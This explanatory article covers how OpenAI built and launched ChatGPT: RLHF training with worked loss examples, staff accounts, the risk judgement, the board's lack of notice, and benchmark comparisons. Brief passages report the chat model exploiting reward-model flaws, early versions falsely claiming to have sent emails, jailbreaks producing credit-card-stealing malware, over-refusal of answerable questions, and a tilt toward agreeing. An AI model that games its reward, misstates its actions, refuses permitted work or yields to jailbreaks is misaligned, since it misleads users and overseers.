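# How OpenAI's staff explained ChatGPT's launch as a research preview of an existing model

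## What did OpenAI release in November 2022, and how was it made?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, put online on 30 November 2022. OpenAI called it a "research preview", meaning a free early version for collecting public feedback. Its builders have since given fairly consistent accounts of it, the fullest of them in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Will Douglas Heaven, 2023), an oral history in *MIT Technology Review*. They said that the language model inside ChatGPT was months old, that its benchmark scores were close to those of earlier models, and that the public reaction surprised them.

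OpenAI made ChatGPT from a model that it had finished by early 2022 and then kept training as a chat assistant for most of the year. Whether ChatGPT was an existing model at launch depends partly on whether "the model" means the one finished by early 2022 or the chat assistant trained from it.

### The model underneath

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Developers make a base model by adjusting the program until its predictions fit a huge collection of writing well, most of it from the web. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a base model can produce text resembling random pages from the internet (*John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, May 2024).

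This makes a base model knowledgeable but awkward to use. On a web page, a question may be followed by a correct answer, a joke or another question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives an example in which the prompt asks GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang.

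Users could get around this with careful prompting, such as typing a few sample questions and answers before the real question. Developers can instead change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the base model further on a much smaller set of examples or ratings until it behaves the way they want. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, a set of models that carry out a single written instruction. InstructGPT started to explain the moon landing when given the earlier prompt about it.

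Before ChatGPT, OpenAI offered these models through its API, a paid programming interface that let developers build them into their own software. It also had a web page called the Playground, where people could try the models in a large text box. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on the API. Around the same time, it finished training the GPT-3.5 family of models. OpenAI (2022) explained in the launch post that it fine-tuned ChatGPT from this family.

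### Training the chatbot

In that post OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. It had trained both with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with slight differences in how it collected the data. In RLHF, people rank a model's answers and the developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer. The launch post included no equations or dataset sizes, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had included both for InstructGPT eight months earlier.

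OpenAI first had human trainers write demonstration conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The trainers could see model-written suggestions while they composed the assistant's lines. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue, and fine-tuned its GPT-3.5 model on the mixture. InstructGPT had used about 40 contractors, with roughly 13,000 prompts in its demonstration data and 33,000 in its ranking data.

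Next, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them by quality. Ranking avoids the need for scores, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, says people give inconsistently, so it works better to show them two outputs and ask which is better. Ranking is still slow. Schulman told Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast *TalkRL*, in a 2022 interview that on an earlier project a rater might spend half an hour on a comparison that yielded one bit of information.

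Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, described the trainers' criteria to Heaven. As with InstructGPT, the company wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and nontoxic. It added criteria for a chat assistant, which should ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, make plain that it was an AI system, and not claim abilities it lacked. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

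OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the standard training loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Training lowers the loss by raising that probability for the answer the person chose.

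If the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a trainer prefers A is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If the trainer does prefer A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the trainer prefers B, the gap counts as −1, the predicted chance of that choice was 27%, and the loss is 1.31. The wrong prediction also produces a larger gradient on the gap, with a size of 0.73 against 0.27 for the right one. If later training widens a correct gap to 3, the loss drops to 0.05, and further training on that pair changes the model little. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every reward would not affect it.

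InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 such pairs, and the loss averages over them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set about 72% of the time, and those of labelers outside it about 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other.

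In the last stage the reward model stands in for the trainers. The chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Schulman had helped invent PPO some years before, and its main feature is that it keeps each adjustment small. InstructGPT's training also had a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the demonstration stage. What the training maximized was, in simplified form,

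$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the earlier model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely pays a penalty of 0.3, so a reward of 1.5 counts as 1.2.

The penalty is there because a reward model only imitates human judgment, and a chat model trained against it learns to exploit its mistakes. Schulman told Chauhan that after a little reinforcement learning, the chat model has exploited some of these flaws, and its answers no longer resemble the ones that people ranked. The remedy is to have people rank the new answers, refit the reward model, and train again. OpenAI did this several times for ChatGPT.

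Schulman noted in the same interview that the method suits tasks with one query, one response and one reward, and that a conversation rewarded only at its end would need a different approach. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's training in this simpler, one-step form by ranking single messages within conversations.

### A year of work on chat

OpenAI's idea for a chat assistant grew out of *WebGPT* (2021), a project Schulman worked on. It connected a language model to a web browser so that the model could look things up and write answers with citations. The team started with trivia questions, then moved to long answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team relied on contractors' demonstrations and comparisons, as ChatGPT's trainers later would. Schulman told Patel that question answering leads naturally to dialogue, because people want to ask follow-up questions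 and vague questions sometimes need clarifying. So the next version was to be conversational.

Schulman's team built that version on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. They quickly found it was good at helping with code. They also gave it web browsing, but played that feature down because the model's own knowledge was so good. Some problems were easy to fix. Early versions, for example, would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalled that about 30 training examples explaining that the model could not do such things were enough to fix this, and that the fix also worked for abilities the examples didn't mention.

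Chat was a side project for much of this time. OpenAI focused its reinforcement-learning work mainly on the instruction-following models that it sold through the API. Schulman said that after a stronger model, GPT-4, finished training in August 2022, people "forgot about chat for a little while". His team kept working on it and eventually merged the instruction data with the chat data to combine the strengths of both. He was speaking from memory a year and a half after the launch, but the launch post confirms that GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and that OpenAI mixed the InstructGPT data into the dialogue data.

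The accounts of the testing are harder to reconcile. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in April 2023 that the team had tried the chat model on "maybe 30 or 40 friends and family". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recalled about 200 paid testers in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). These were probably different groups. Leike also mentioned an early-access program for trusted users, and sessions in which staff and outside groups tried to make the model produce unwanted responses.

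### What OpenAI promised at launch

OpenAI's public claims were modest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced ChatGPT on Twitter as an "early demo" and "very much a research release" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that the dialogue format let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. The post included no benchmark scores. The company asked users to report bad outputs, especially harmful ones that might come up in ordinary use, and ran a feedback contest with a prize of up to $500 in API credits. It also promised regular updates.

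It listed five flaws:

- ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense.
- Small changes in wording could decide whether it answered a question correctly or claimed not to know.
- It was wordy and overused certain phrases.
- It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant, when ideally it would ask.
- It sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias, and OpenAI expected the filter that it had put in front of the model to make mistakes in both directions.

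Several of these problems come from the training. OpenAI gave three reasons for the wrong answers. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer. The demonstrations also misled it, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, but trainers write from their own knowledge. If a trainer supplies the date of an obscure battle and the model has no record of it, the model learns to produce a confident date.

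The wordiness came from the trainers too, who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, a bias Schulman had described to Chauhan before the launch. The best-known stock phrase was "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Leike told Heaven that nobody had explicitly put the line in, and that human raters had ranked it highly. The guessing is more awkward for OpenAI, because follow-up questions were among the things its raters were supposed to reward, and that part of the training had not yet worked.

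### The people giving the accounts

Most of what outsiders know about the launch comes from six people. Altman was chief executive and Brockman was president. Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Leike ran the alignment team, whose job was to make AI systems do what their users want. Liam Fedus was a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, and Sandhini Agarwal worked on policy.

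Some of them were closer to the work than others. The headline of Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (January 2023) credited Altman with building the technology, but he is not among the more than 80 people named in the launch post's acknowledgments. The other five are all named. Schulman is listed first, ahead of a small alphabetical group that includes Fedus, which suggests that these two can describe the training in the most detail.

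Heaven interviewed Schulman, Leike, Fedus and Agarwal for the oral history, which MIT Technology Review published on 3 March 2023, three months after the launch. It consists of their answers, edited for length and clarity, and linking paragraphs by Heaven. The questions are omitted, so it is hard to tell what prompted a given remark. At one point Agarwal agrees with something Leike has just said, so at least some of them seem to have talked together. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate recollections would be. All four still worked for OpenAI and knew by then that ChatGPT was a hit.

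## Why did OpenAI release it, and what did staff expect?

Most OpenAI staff who guessed how many people would use ChatGPT expected tens of thousands, but it had a million users within five days. On the record, staff have mostly said they released it to collect feedback and to get AI into people's hands early. Brockman later said he also wanted to test the company's servers before GPT-4 arrived. Anonymous sources told reporters that OpenAI also released it because some executives feared a rival would launch a chatbot first.

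The low expectations also affected the safety work. Staff judged ChatGPT's risks by comparing it with models that were already public, without accounting for how many more people would use it.

### How surprised were they?

The four people Heaven interviewed had different expectations before the launch. Schulman expected people to find ChatGPT intuitive and thought it would gain a following, but not mainstream popularity. Fedus knew that many earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed and thought the odds were against this one, but the private beta had given him some confidence that people would enjoy it. Leike said three months after the launch that the team still did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral.

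"None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes in an early 2023 article that Willison (2025) quoted, adding that nobody had found it really useful. This can't be true of everyone, since Schulman expected a following and pushed for the release. In a 2026 interview with Stratechery, Brockman described "my prediction error" as failing to see that people would love GPT-3.5.

As an example, he said OpenAI had to pay the 200 or so testers to use the chatbot. Unpaid testers were not much keener. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team shared the prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, emailed each of them every day to check in. Fedus recalled that about 10 percent used it daily, which is about five people. But Christina Kim, a researcher on the project, remembered two company founders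 who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged that people close to the details could see signs of demand, but said that from further away ChatGPT did not look like a product people wanted. This may be why Fedus, who worked on the chatbot, was more hopeful than Brockman.

Staff guesses from before the launch are better evidence of what they expected than these later recollections. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced the passage, which cites a single employee as the source for the betting pool. The article as a whole drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*.

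The Verge later described a poll on OpenAI's Slack. Most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. If this was the same contest, the top guess is wrong in one of the accounts. Either way, most people guessed far too low, since a million users is 20 to 100 times what most people in the Slack poll guessed.

The launch arrangements fit these guesses. Turley told The Verge that he would not have released ChatGPT just before a holiday if he had known it would be a big deal. He had planned to come back after the break and see what people wanted from an AI assistant. In a podcast episode from OpenAI (2025), he recalled that the company ran out of database connections and of GPUs, the chips that run the model, because it had not prepared to run a product. Staff got through the winter break with an error page with a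 humorous poem about the site being down.

Turley took several days to believe the numbers. On the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On the second he thought ChatGPT might be a local craze among Japanese Reddit users. On the third he saw it was going viral but was sure it would fade, and by the fourth he thought it would change the world.

Altman seems to have taken longer to see that interest would last. Andrew Mayne, who hosts the podcast and was at OpenAI during the launch, recalled Altman telling the staff Christmas party that it would die down. Yet on launch day Altman had written on Twitter that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal". He apparently expected more from the technology than from this release.

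The user figures after the first million are less certain. In December, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users, and Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such fast growth. Two people who saw the exchange described it to Roose (2023) for *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times column. Two people with knowledge of the figures also told Roose that by early February ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day.

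Forbes (2023) put the number of users that winter at just over 5 million. Another figure in circulation, 100 million, came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a post about Roose's column, considered the 30 million figure much more reliable.

### Why staff underestimated it

Brockman blamed his misjudgment on GPT-4, which had finished training about three months before ChatGPT's launch. He told Stratechery that whenever OpenAI has a new model, staff focus on it and see only flaws in the previous one. GPT-4 could give sensible answers to almost any question and had earned the top mark on AP Biology, a college-level exam for American high-school students. He said it was obvious from the first conversation that GPT-4 would change the world.

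Brockman expected a language model to take off, but he thought it would be GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He overestimated how good a model had to be before the public would want it. Hardly anyone outside the company had seen GPT-4, so new users could not be disappointed by comparing ChatGPT with it.

Others had given similar explanations much earlier. Agarwal told Heaven that staff work on these models so much that they forget how surprising the models can be to outsiders. A month before that, Roose reported that some employees had become desensitized by daily exposure to the newest systems and thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. (The two years are counted from GPT-3, since GPT-3.5 was less than a year old.) Brockman therefore probably didn't come up with his explanation years later.

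Staff had other reasons for doubt. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped earlier that year, and in November Meta withdrew another language model, Galactica, after three days because it generated false research. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference in 2022, and almost nobody noticed. ChatGPT also had obvious faults, and Fedus told The Verge that "it couldn't even do arithmetic."

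Mark Chen, then a researcher and later OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the OpenAI podcast that the doubts lasted until the night before the launch. He said Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, asked the model ten tough questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. As Chen remembered it, OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch at all.

Kim and Fedus, however, told The Verge that Schulman had cast the deciding vote. According to the article, he made the final call two weeks before the launch. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was still willing to cancel after that. But Chen called the ten questions a "very famous story" inside the company, so the details may have changed as people retold it.

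Until roughly the day before the launch, Turley said, staff planned to call the chatbot "Chat with GPT-3.5", but they shortened the name because it was hard to pronounce. Roose had reported the same working name in 2023. The original name described what many of them thought they were releasing, a way to chat with a model that developers already knew.

### Why release it in November?

For part of that autumn, OpenAI had no plans to release the chatbot. According to the Forbes article that Willison (2025) quoted, Altman and his colleagues shelved it to concentrate on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI products.

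The interviews in The Verge support part of this. The team had debated narrowing the chatbot to help with meetings, writing or coding, and Schulman had argued for keeping it general. The failure of the narrower tools explains why OpenAI went back to the chatbot, but not why it hurried to release it. Roose reported that in mid-November an executive told staff to release the chatbot in two weeks. The instruction confused some of them, because the company had spent all year preparing GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots.

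Fear of competitors may explain the rush. People with knowledge of the company told Roose that some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, published on the third anniversary of the launch, likewise reports that Altman pushed for the release to beat competitors, despite staff concerns that ChatGPT was not ready.

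This motive comes from press reports, and OpenAI declined to comment to Roose. In interviews about the launch, the named staff gave other reasons. That is only weak evidence against the reports, because a company has little to gain from volunteering that it rushed out a product to beat a competitor. Kim and Fedus recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or something more polished, while Schulman and Altman pushed for an early release because both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

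The best-supported explanation for the release is that OpenAI wanted feedback. In the launch post, as quoted in The Verge's *ChatGPT started a new kind of AI race* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was introducing ChatGPT "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". Roose's anonymous sources agreed, and added that executives hoped to use the feedback to improve GPT-4.

The team also acted as if it wanted feedback quickly. Turley said on the OpenAI podcast that they deliberately kept the product small. They left out chat history, although they thought people would probably want it, and it became the first thing users asked for. He said there was always a case for two more weeks of training, but the approaching holidays worked as a deadline. Mayne recalled that anything that missed a certain point in November tended to slip to February. Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI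 was updating ChatGPT in response to complaints, including some about its wordiness.

Brockman told Stratechery that his own reason was to have servers and software that had already coped with real users by the time GPT-4 came out. He may well have thought so in 2022, but he gave this account almost four years later, after the launch had severely tested OpenAI's systems. Even the login system became a bottleneck, and staff rushed to move more efficient code from the research side into the public service. Forbes reported that OpenAI sent some of the traffic to the supercomputer it used for training, while work on GPT-4 and other future models became a lower priority.

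OpenAI could have acted on all of these reasons at once without thinking highly of GPT-3.5. An older model was good enough for gathering complaints, putting load on the servers and releasing a chatbot before a competitor did.

### How the team judged the risk

Staff's view of ChatGPT as an existing model also shaped their safety preparations. Agarwal told Heaven that the team did not think of it as "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already available and they knew it was "safe enough". Testing turned up unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds. The training on human preferences also reassured her, because it had taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests.

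Schulman said the team worried most about factual accuracy. Because InstructGPT and other language models were already available, they decided that ChatGPT would be ready to release if it was better than those models on accuracy and other safety issues. Before the launch, they confirmed that it seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than other models, though Schulman acknowledged that their evaluations were limited.

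This test makes sense only if about the same number of people use both models in about the same way. In that case, withholding a slightly better model does little to protect people who can already get a worse one. GPT-3.5 had proved safe enough among developers and others who sought it out, but ChatGPT was free to anyone with a web browser.

Suppose ChatGPT gave harmful answers half as often as the older model. It would easily pass Schulman's test. But if a million people used it, each asking as many questions as before, it would still give ten times as many harmful answers as the older model would have given to 50,000 people. Most guesses in the Slack poll had an upper end of about 50,000, so underestimating ChatGPT's popularity also meant underestimating its risk.

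Agarwal later said that ChatGPT's popularity had made problems the staff already knew about critical, and that the right behavior for a model depends on the context in which people use it. Schulman acknowledged that he had underestimated how much users would probe the chatbot's politics, and thought that better choices in collecting the training data could have reduced the problem. The team also had to deal with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits. Users got ChatGPT to write malware for stealing credit card numbers, among other things.

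Leike's defense was that OpenAI had known jailbreaking was possible, and that the real safety problems are very hard to foresee before a system is in use. He therefore put a lot of weight on watching what users did and reacting to it, while still preventing the problems the company could foresee. But if he is right that prediction is so hard, OpenAI also had less reason to rely on a comparison made before the launch.

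It is unclear how thorough the final testing was. Heaven wrote that the team did nothing different from its earlier releases, but Leike described extra attempts to break the model, in which "everybody at OpenAI" took part. Kim told The Verge that two weeks before the launch, much of the system was built but nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the remaining time on that testing.

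"Everybody" was probably an exaggeration. Hao and Warzel reported, in the passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, that many employees not directly involved in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realize it had happened. OpenAI had around 375 employees at the time of Roose's column. Some of them could also have tested the model without knowing when it would come out.

### What the board knew

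Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, said the directors didn't know about the launch in advance either. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told The TED AI Show in May 2024, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She must have meant the outside directors, since Altman was on the board. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

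Toner had helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, days before he returned, and she cited the launch as an example of his withholding information. That gives her a reason to present it in a bad light. But she repeated the claim in court in May 2026, while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported. Robertson and Lopatto, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reported that she said she found out from screenshots and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

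Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported her at the same trial. Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

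The judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. That does not settle the matter, because Musk's case, as KTVU's *Live updates* summarized it, was that Altman and Brockman had turned OpenAI toward making money without his knowledge. Executives who thought they were adding a chat window to a months-old model may have seen nothing to tell the board about, but the directors disagreed, if Zilis's account is right.

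## Was it really an existing model with no new capability?

The base model inside ChatGPT was not new. When ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, developers had had access to GPT-3.5 through the API for eight and a half months. But they had had a version trained with RLHF for only two days, and the version trained on conversations was new to everyone except OpenAI's testers. In benchmark tests the following year, ChatGPT was clearly better than its closest API relative at arithmetic and about as good, on average, at other tasks.

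### What the staff claimed

Leike made the broadest claim, telling Heaven that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously" and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said only that the models' raw technical capabilities did not differ substantially "as assessed by standard benchmarks", so his claim allows for improvements that benchmarks miss.

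Fedus said OpenAI had made ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, using a similar method, so the company didn't want to oversell it. He added that the conversational data had turned out to have "a big positive impact", which is slightly at odds with what Leike said.

It was easy for OpenAI's staff to be modest about ChatGPT once it was famous, but Leike had said nearly the same thing about a different model two days before the launch. On 28 November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, its newest model for developers. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) quoted Leike as saying that it scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. He evidently held this view of fine-tuning before anyone knew that ChatGPT would be a hit.

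Schulman was consistent too. In April 2023 he told Manke that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models "of similar quality", though he also thought it made things up a little less.

### Which model was it?

"GPT-3.5" covers several models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's documentation to show how they are related. The base model was code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of code.

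OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning the base model with a method it called FeedME. FeedME is supervised training on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7. It doesn't use a reward model or reinforcement learning. OpenAI added those only with text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO.

The dates come from other sources. OpenAI listed code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 as available in the API when it announced new editing features. A forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, dates that announcement to 15 March 2022. The date for text-davinci-003 comes from *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* by Scale, which supplied the human feedback for that model.

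| Model | Available | Starting point | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | API, by 15 March 2022 | None (base model) | Prediction of text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | API, by 15 March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning (FeedME) |
| text-davinci-003 | API, 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002, which it improved on | RLHF with PPO |
| ChatGPT | Website, 30 November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI did not name | RLHF with PPO, including conversations |

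Leike's "almost a year" therefore generously rounds up eight and a half months, and it applies to the base model and its supervised version. None of this documentation shows an RLHF-trained GPT-3.5 model in the API before text-davinci-003. The evidence has a small gap because OpenAI also released two editing models in March 2022 without explaining in its announcement how it had trained them.

According to Ye and colleagues, even text-davinci-001, an InstructGPT model that OpenAI built on GPT-3, was trained only with FeedME. So developers may have had very little experience of the full method before that last week of November.

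The names made this hard to follow. In March 2022 OpenAI called the two models new versions of GPT-3 and Codex, its coding model, and did not mention GPT-3.5. Eight months later Scale still called text-davinci-003 a GPT-3 model.

The oral history contains a mistake that probably comes from this confusion. In one of his linking paragraphs, Heaven wrote that the InstructGPT of January 2022 was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, but Ouyang and colleagues built it from the GPT-3 models of 2020.

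If Fedus meant the January models when he said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT shared a language model, he was wrong in the same way. But he may have meant text-davinci-002, which was also called InstructGPT and did come from GPT-3.5.

It is also unclear which GPT-3.5 model OpenAI turned into ChatGPT. Ye and colleagues wrote that OpenAI based gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model it later sold through its API, on text-davinci-003. They suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo might be a smaller model, which could explain its weaker results on some tasks. Fine-tuning does not change a model's size, so both claims can be true only if OpenAI shrank the model in another step.

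### What outsiders could have built

Patel asked Schulman in 2024 whether anybody could have made ChatGPT first with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which might have been possible if the model was already available. Schulman answered, "Not exactly."

Schulman did not remember which models outsiders could fine-tune at the time. He thought that if GPT-3.5 had been one of them, they could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT. A single round of training on human-written conversations would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting examples it might not be able to produce itself. Outsiders would have needed several rounds, either with reinforcement learning or with people editing the model's answers and training it on the edits.

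GPT-3.5 probably was not one of the models that could be fine-tuned. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its record of retired models, includes a July 2023 list of the fine-tunable models about to be retired. All four were GPT-3 base models.

Schulman also mentioned an instruction-following model, trained with reinforcement learning, that OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT. This must be text-davinci-003. He said that putting a chat wrapper on it (software that presents a model as a conversation) would also have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. He said the model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limitations.

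This is a concession that the two models differed little, but developers had only two days to use text-davinci-003 before ChatGPT appeared. Before text-davinci-003, the best model they could build on was text-davinci-002, which was not trained with reinforcement learning.

Schulman thought the chat format had improved the training. For the instruction models, labelers had to judge whether a continuation of a text was helpful, which he called a poorly defined task. With chat, they already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. He said the resulting model had a more coherent personality and was more sensible about its limitations. This may be what Fedus meant by the big effect of the conversational data.

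### What the benchmarks found

In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared gpt-3.5-turbo with text-davinci-003 on 20 datasets. They gave the models instructions but no worked examples. On the reasoning tests, they asked each question with and without the line "Let's think step by step", which gets a model to write out its working before it answers.

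Some of their results, in percent:

| Test | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, arithmetic word problems, plain | 24.2 | 79.8 |
| MultiArith, step by step | 83.7 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K, harder math word problems, plain | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| GSM8K, step by step | 59.5 | 78.9 |
| Coin Flip, tracking a coin through several turns, step by step | 97.8 | 65.8 |
| RTE, whether one text follows from another | 80.1 | 85.9 |
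| MuTual, reasoning about a dialogue | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| CoNLL03, finding names in text (F1 score) | 53.5 | 53.2 |

If we count only the better of the two prompts wherever there were two, ChatGPT scored higher on 13 datasets, lower on six and the same on one. Its average lead was about three points, almost all of it from the six arithmetic datasets, where it led by about nine points on average. On the other 14, its average lead was 0.3 points. These averages are crude because they mix different kinds of score and average out large differences in both directions, such as a 32-point loss on Coin Flip and a 19-point gain on tracking shuffled objects. Still, they fit Schulman's claim fairly well outside arithmetic.

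Much of the difference on the easier arithmetic problems disappears with a better prompt. Asked plainly, text-davinci-003 solved 24% of the MultiArith problems and ChatGPT solved 80%. With an extra line asking it to work step by step, text-davinci-003 reached 84%. It could already solve most of these problems, but the user had to know to add that line. On the harder GSM8K problems, ChatGPT was still 19 points ahead when both models worked step by step, which looks like a gain in capability.

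Some of the other gains may reflect a greater tendency to agree. On RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, ChatGPT was right 92.5% of the time when the second text did follow, against 70.6% for text-davinci-003. When it did not follow, ChatGPT was right only 78.6% of the time, against 90.8%. The tendency to agree raised ChatGPT's overall score despite the lower accuracy on these cases. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in yes-or-no questions about a passage and suggested that human feedback might have caused it.

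Human feedback may also explain why ChatGPT did worse on summaries. Its summaries averaged 36.6 words, compared with 20 for the reference summaries, and the scoring method favors close matches to the references. But when Qin and colleagues asked for no more than 25 words, the score dropped slightly further, so length doesn't fully explain the low score.

Ye and colleagues tested six models on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks, none of them arithmetic. They too found that gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 performed comparably on most tasks, but gpt-3.5-turbo did worse at reading comprehension, labeling parts of speech and extracting relationships from text.

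The base model's results fit Leike's claim even better. One task was to judge what laptop reviewers thought of particular features. Without examples in the prompt, the base model, code-davinci-002, got 92.9% right, against 83.8% for text-davinci-003 and 85.6% for gpt-3.5-turbo. With three examples, it got 97.0% and gpt-3.5-turbo got 90.8%.

Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF mainly makes answers more human-like and reduces the model's ability on some tasks. However, they tested the base model on only 100 examples per dataset and the two newer models on the full datasets. A score of 93% on 100 examples has a margin of error of about five points either way, so small differences between the base model and the others could be due to chance.

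Scale ran a smaller test that separates ability from ease of use more clearly. It had text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four labeled examples in the prompt, the older model did slightly better, at 91.6% against 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and about the same as the older model's with examples.

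On this task, RLHF saved users from writing examples but did not raise the best score they could get. text-davinci-003 did improve on poetry, managing to rhyme when asked, which text-davinci-002 largely failed to do. Scale had an interest in showing that its human feedback worked, but the review scores do not make the newer model look good.

None of these studies tested ChatGPT as it was at launch. Scale compared only API models. Ye and colleagues published in March 2023, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times. Qin and colleagues first released their paper in February 2023, but they report experiments run from 15 to 21 June.

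This matters most for arithmetic. Fedus remembered the launch version as unable to do any. He was surely exaggerating, but some of the gain that Qin and colleagues measured could have come from later training, so their results can't show that Schulman was wrong about the version he released.

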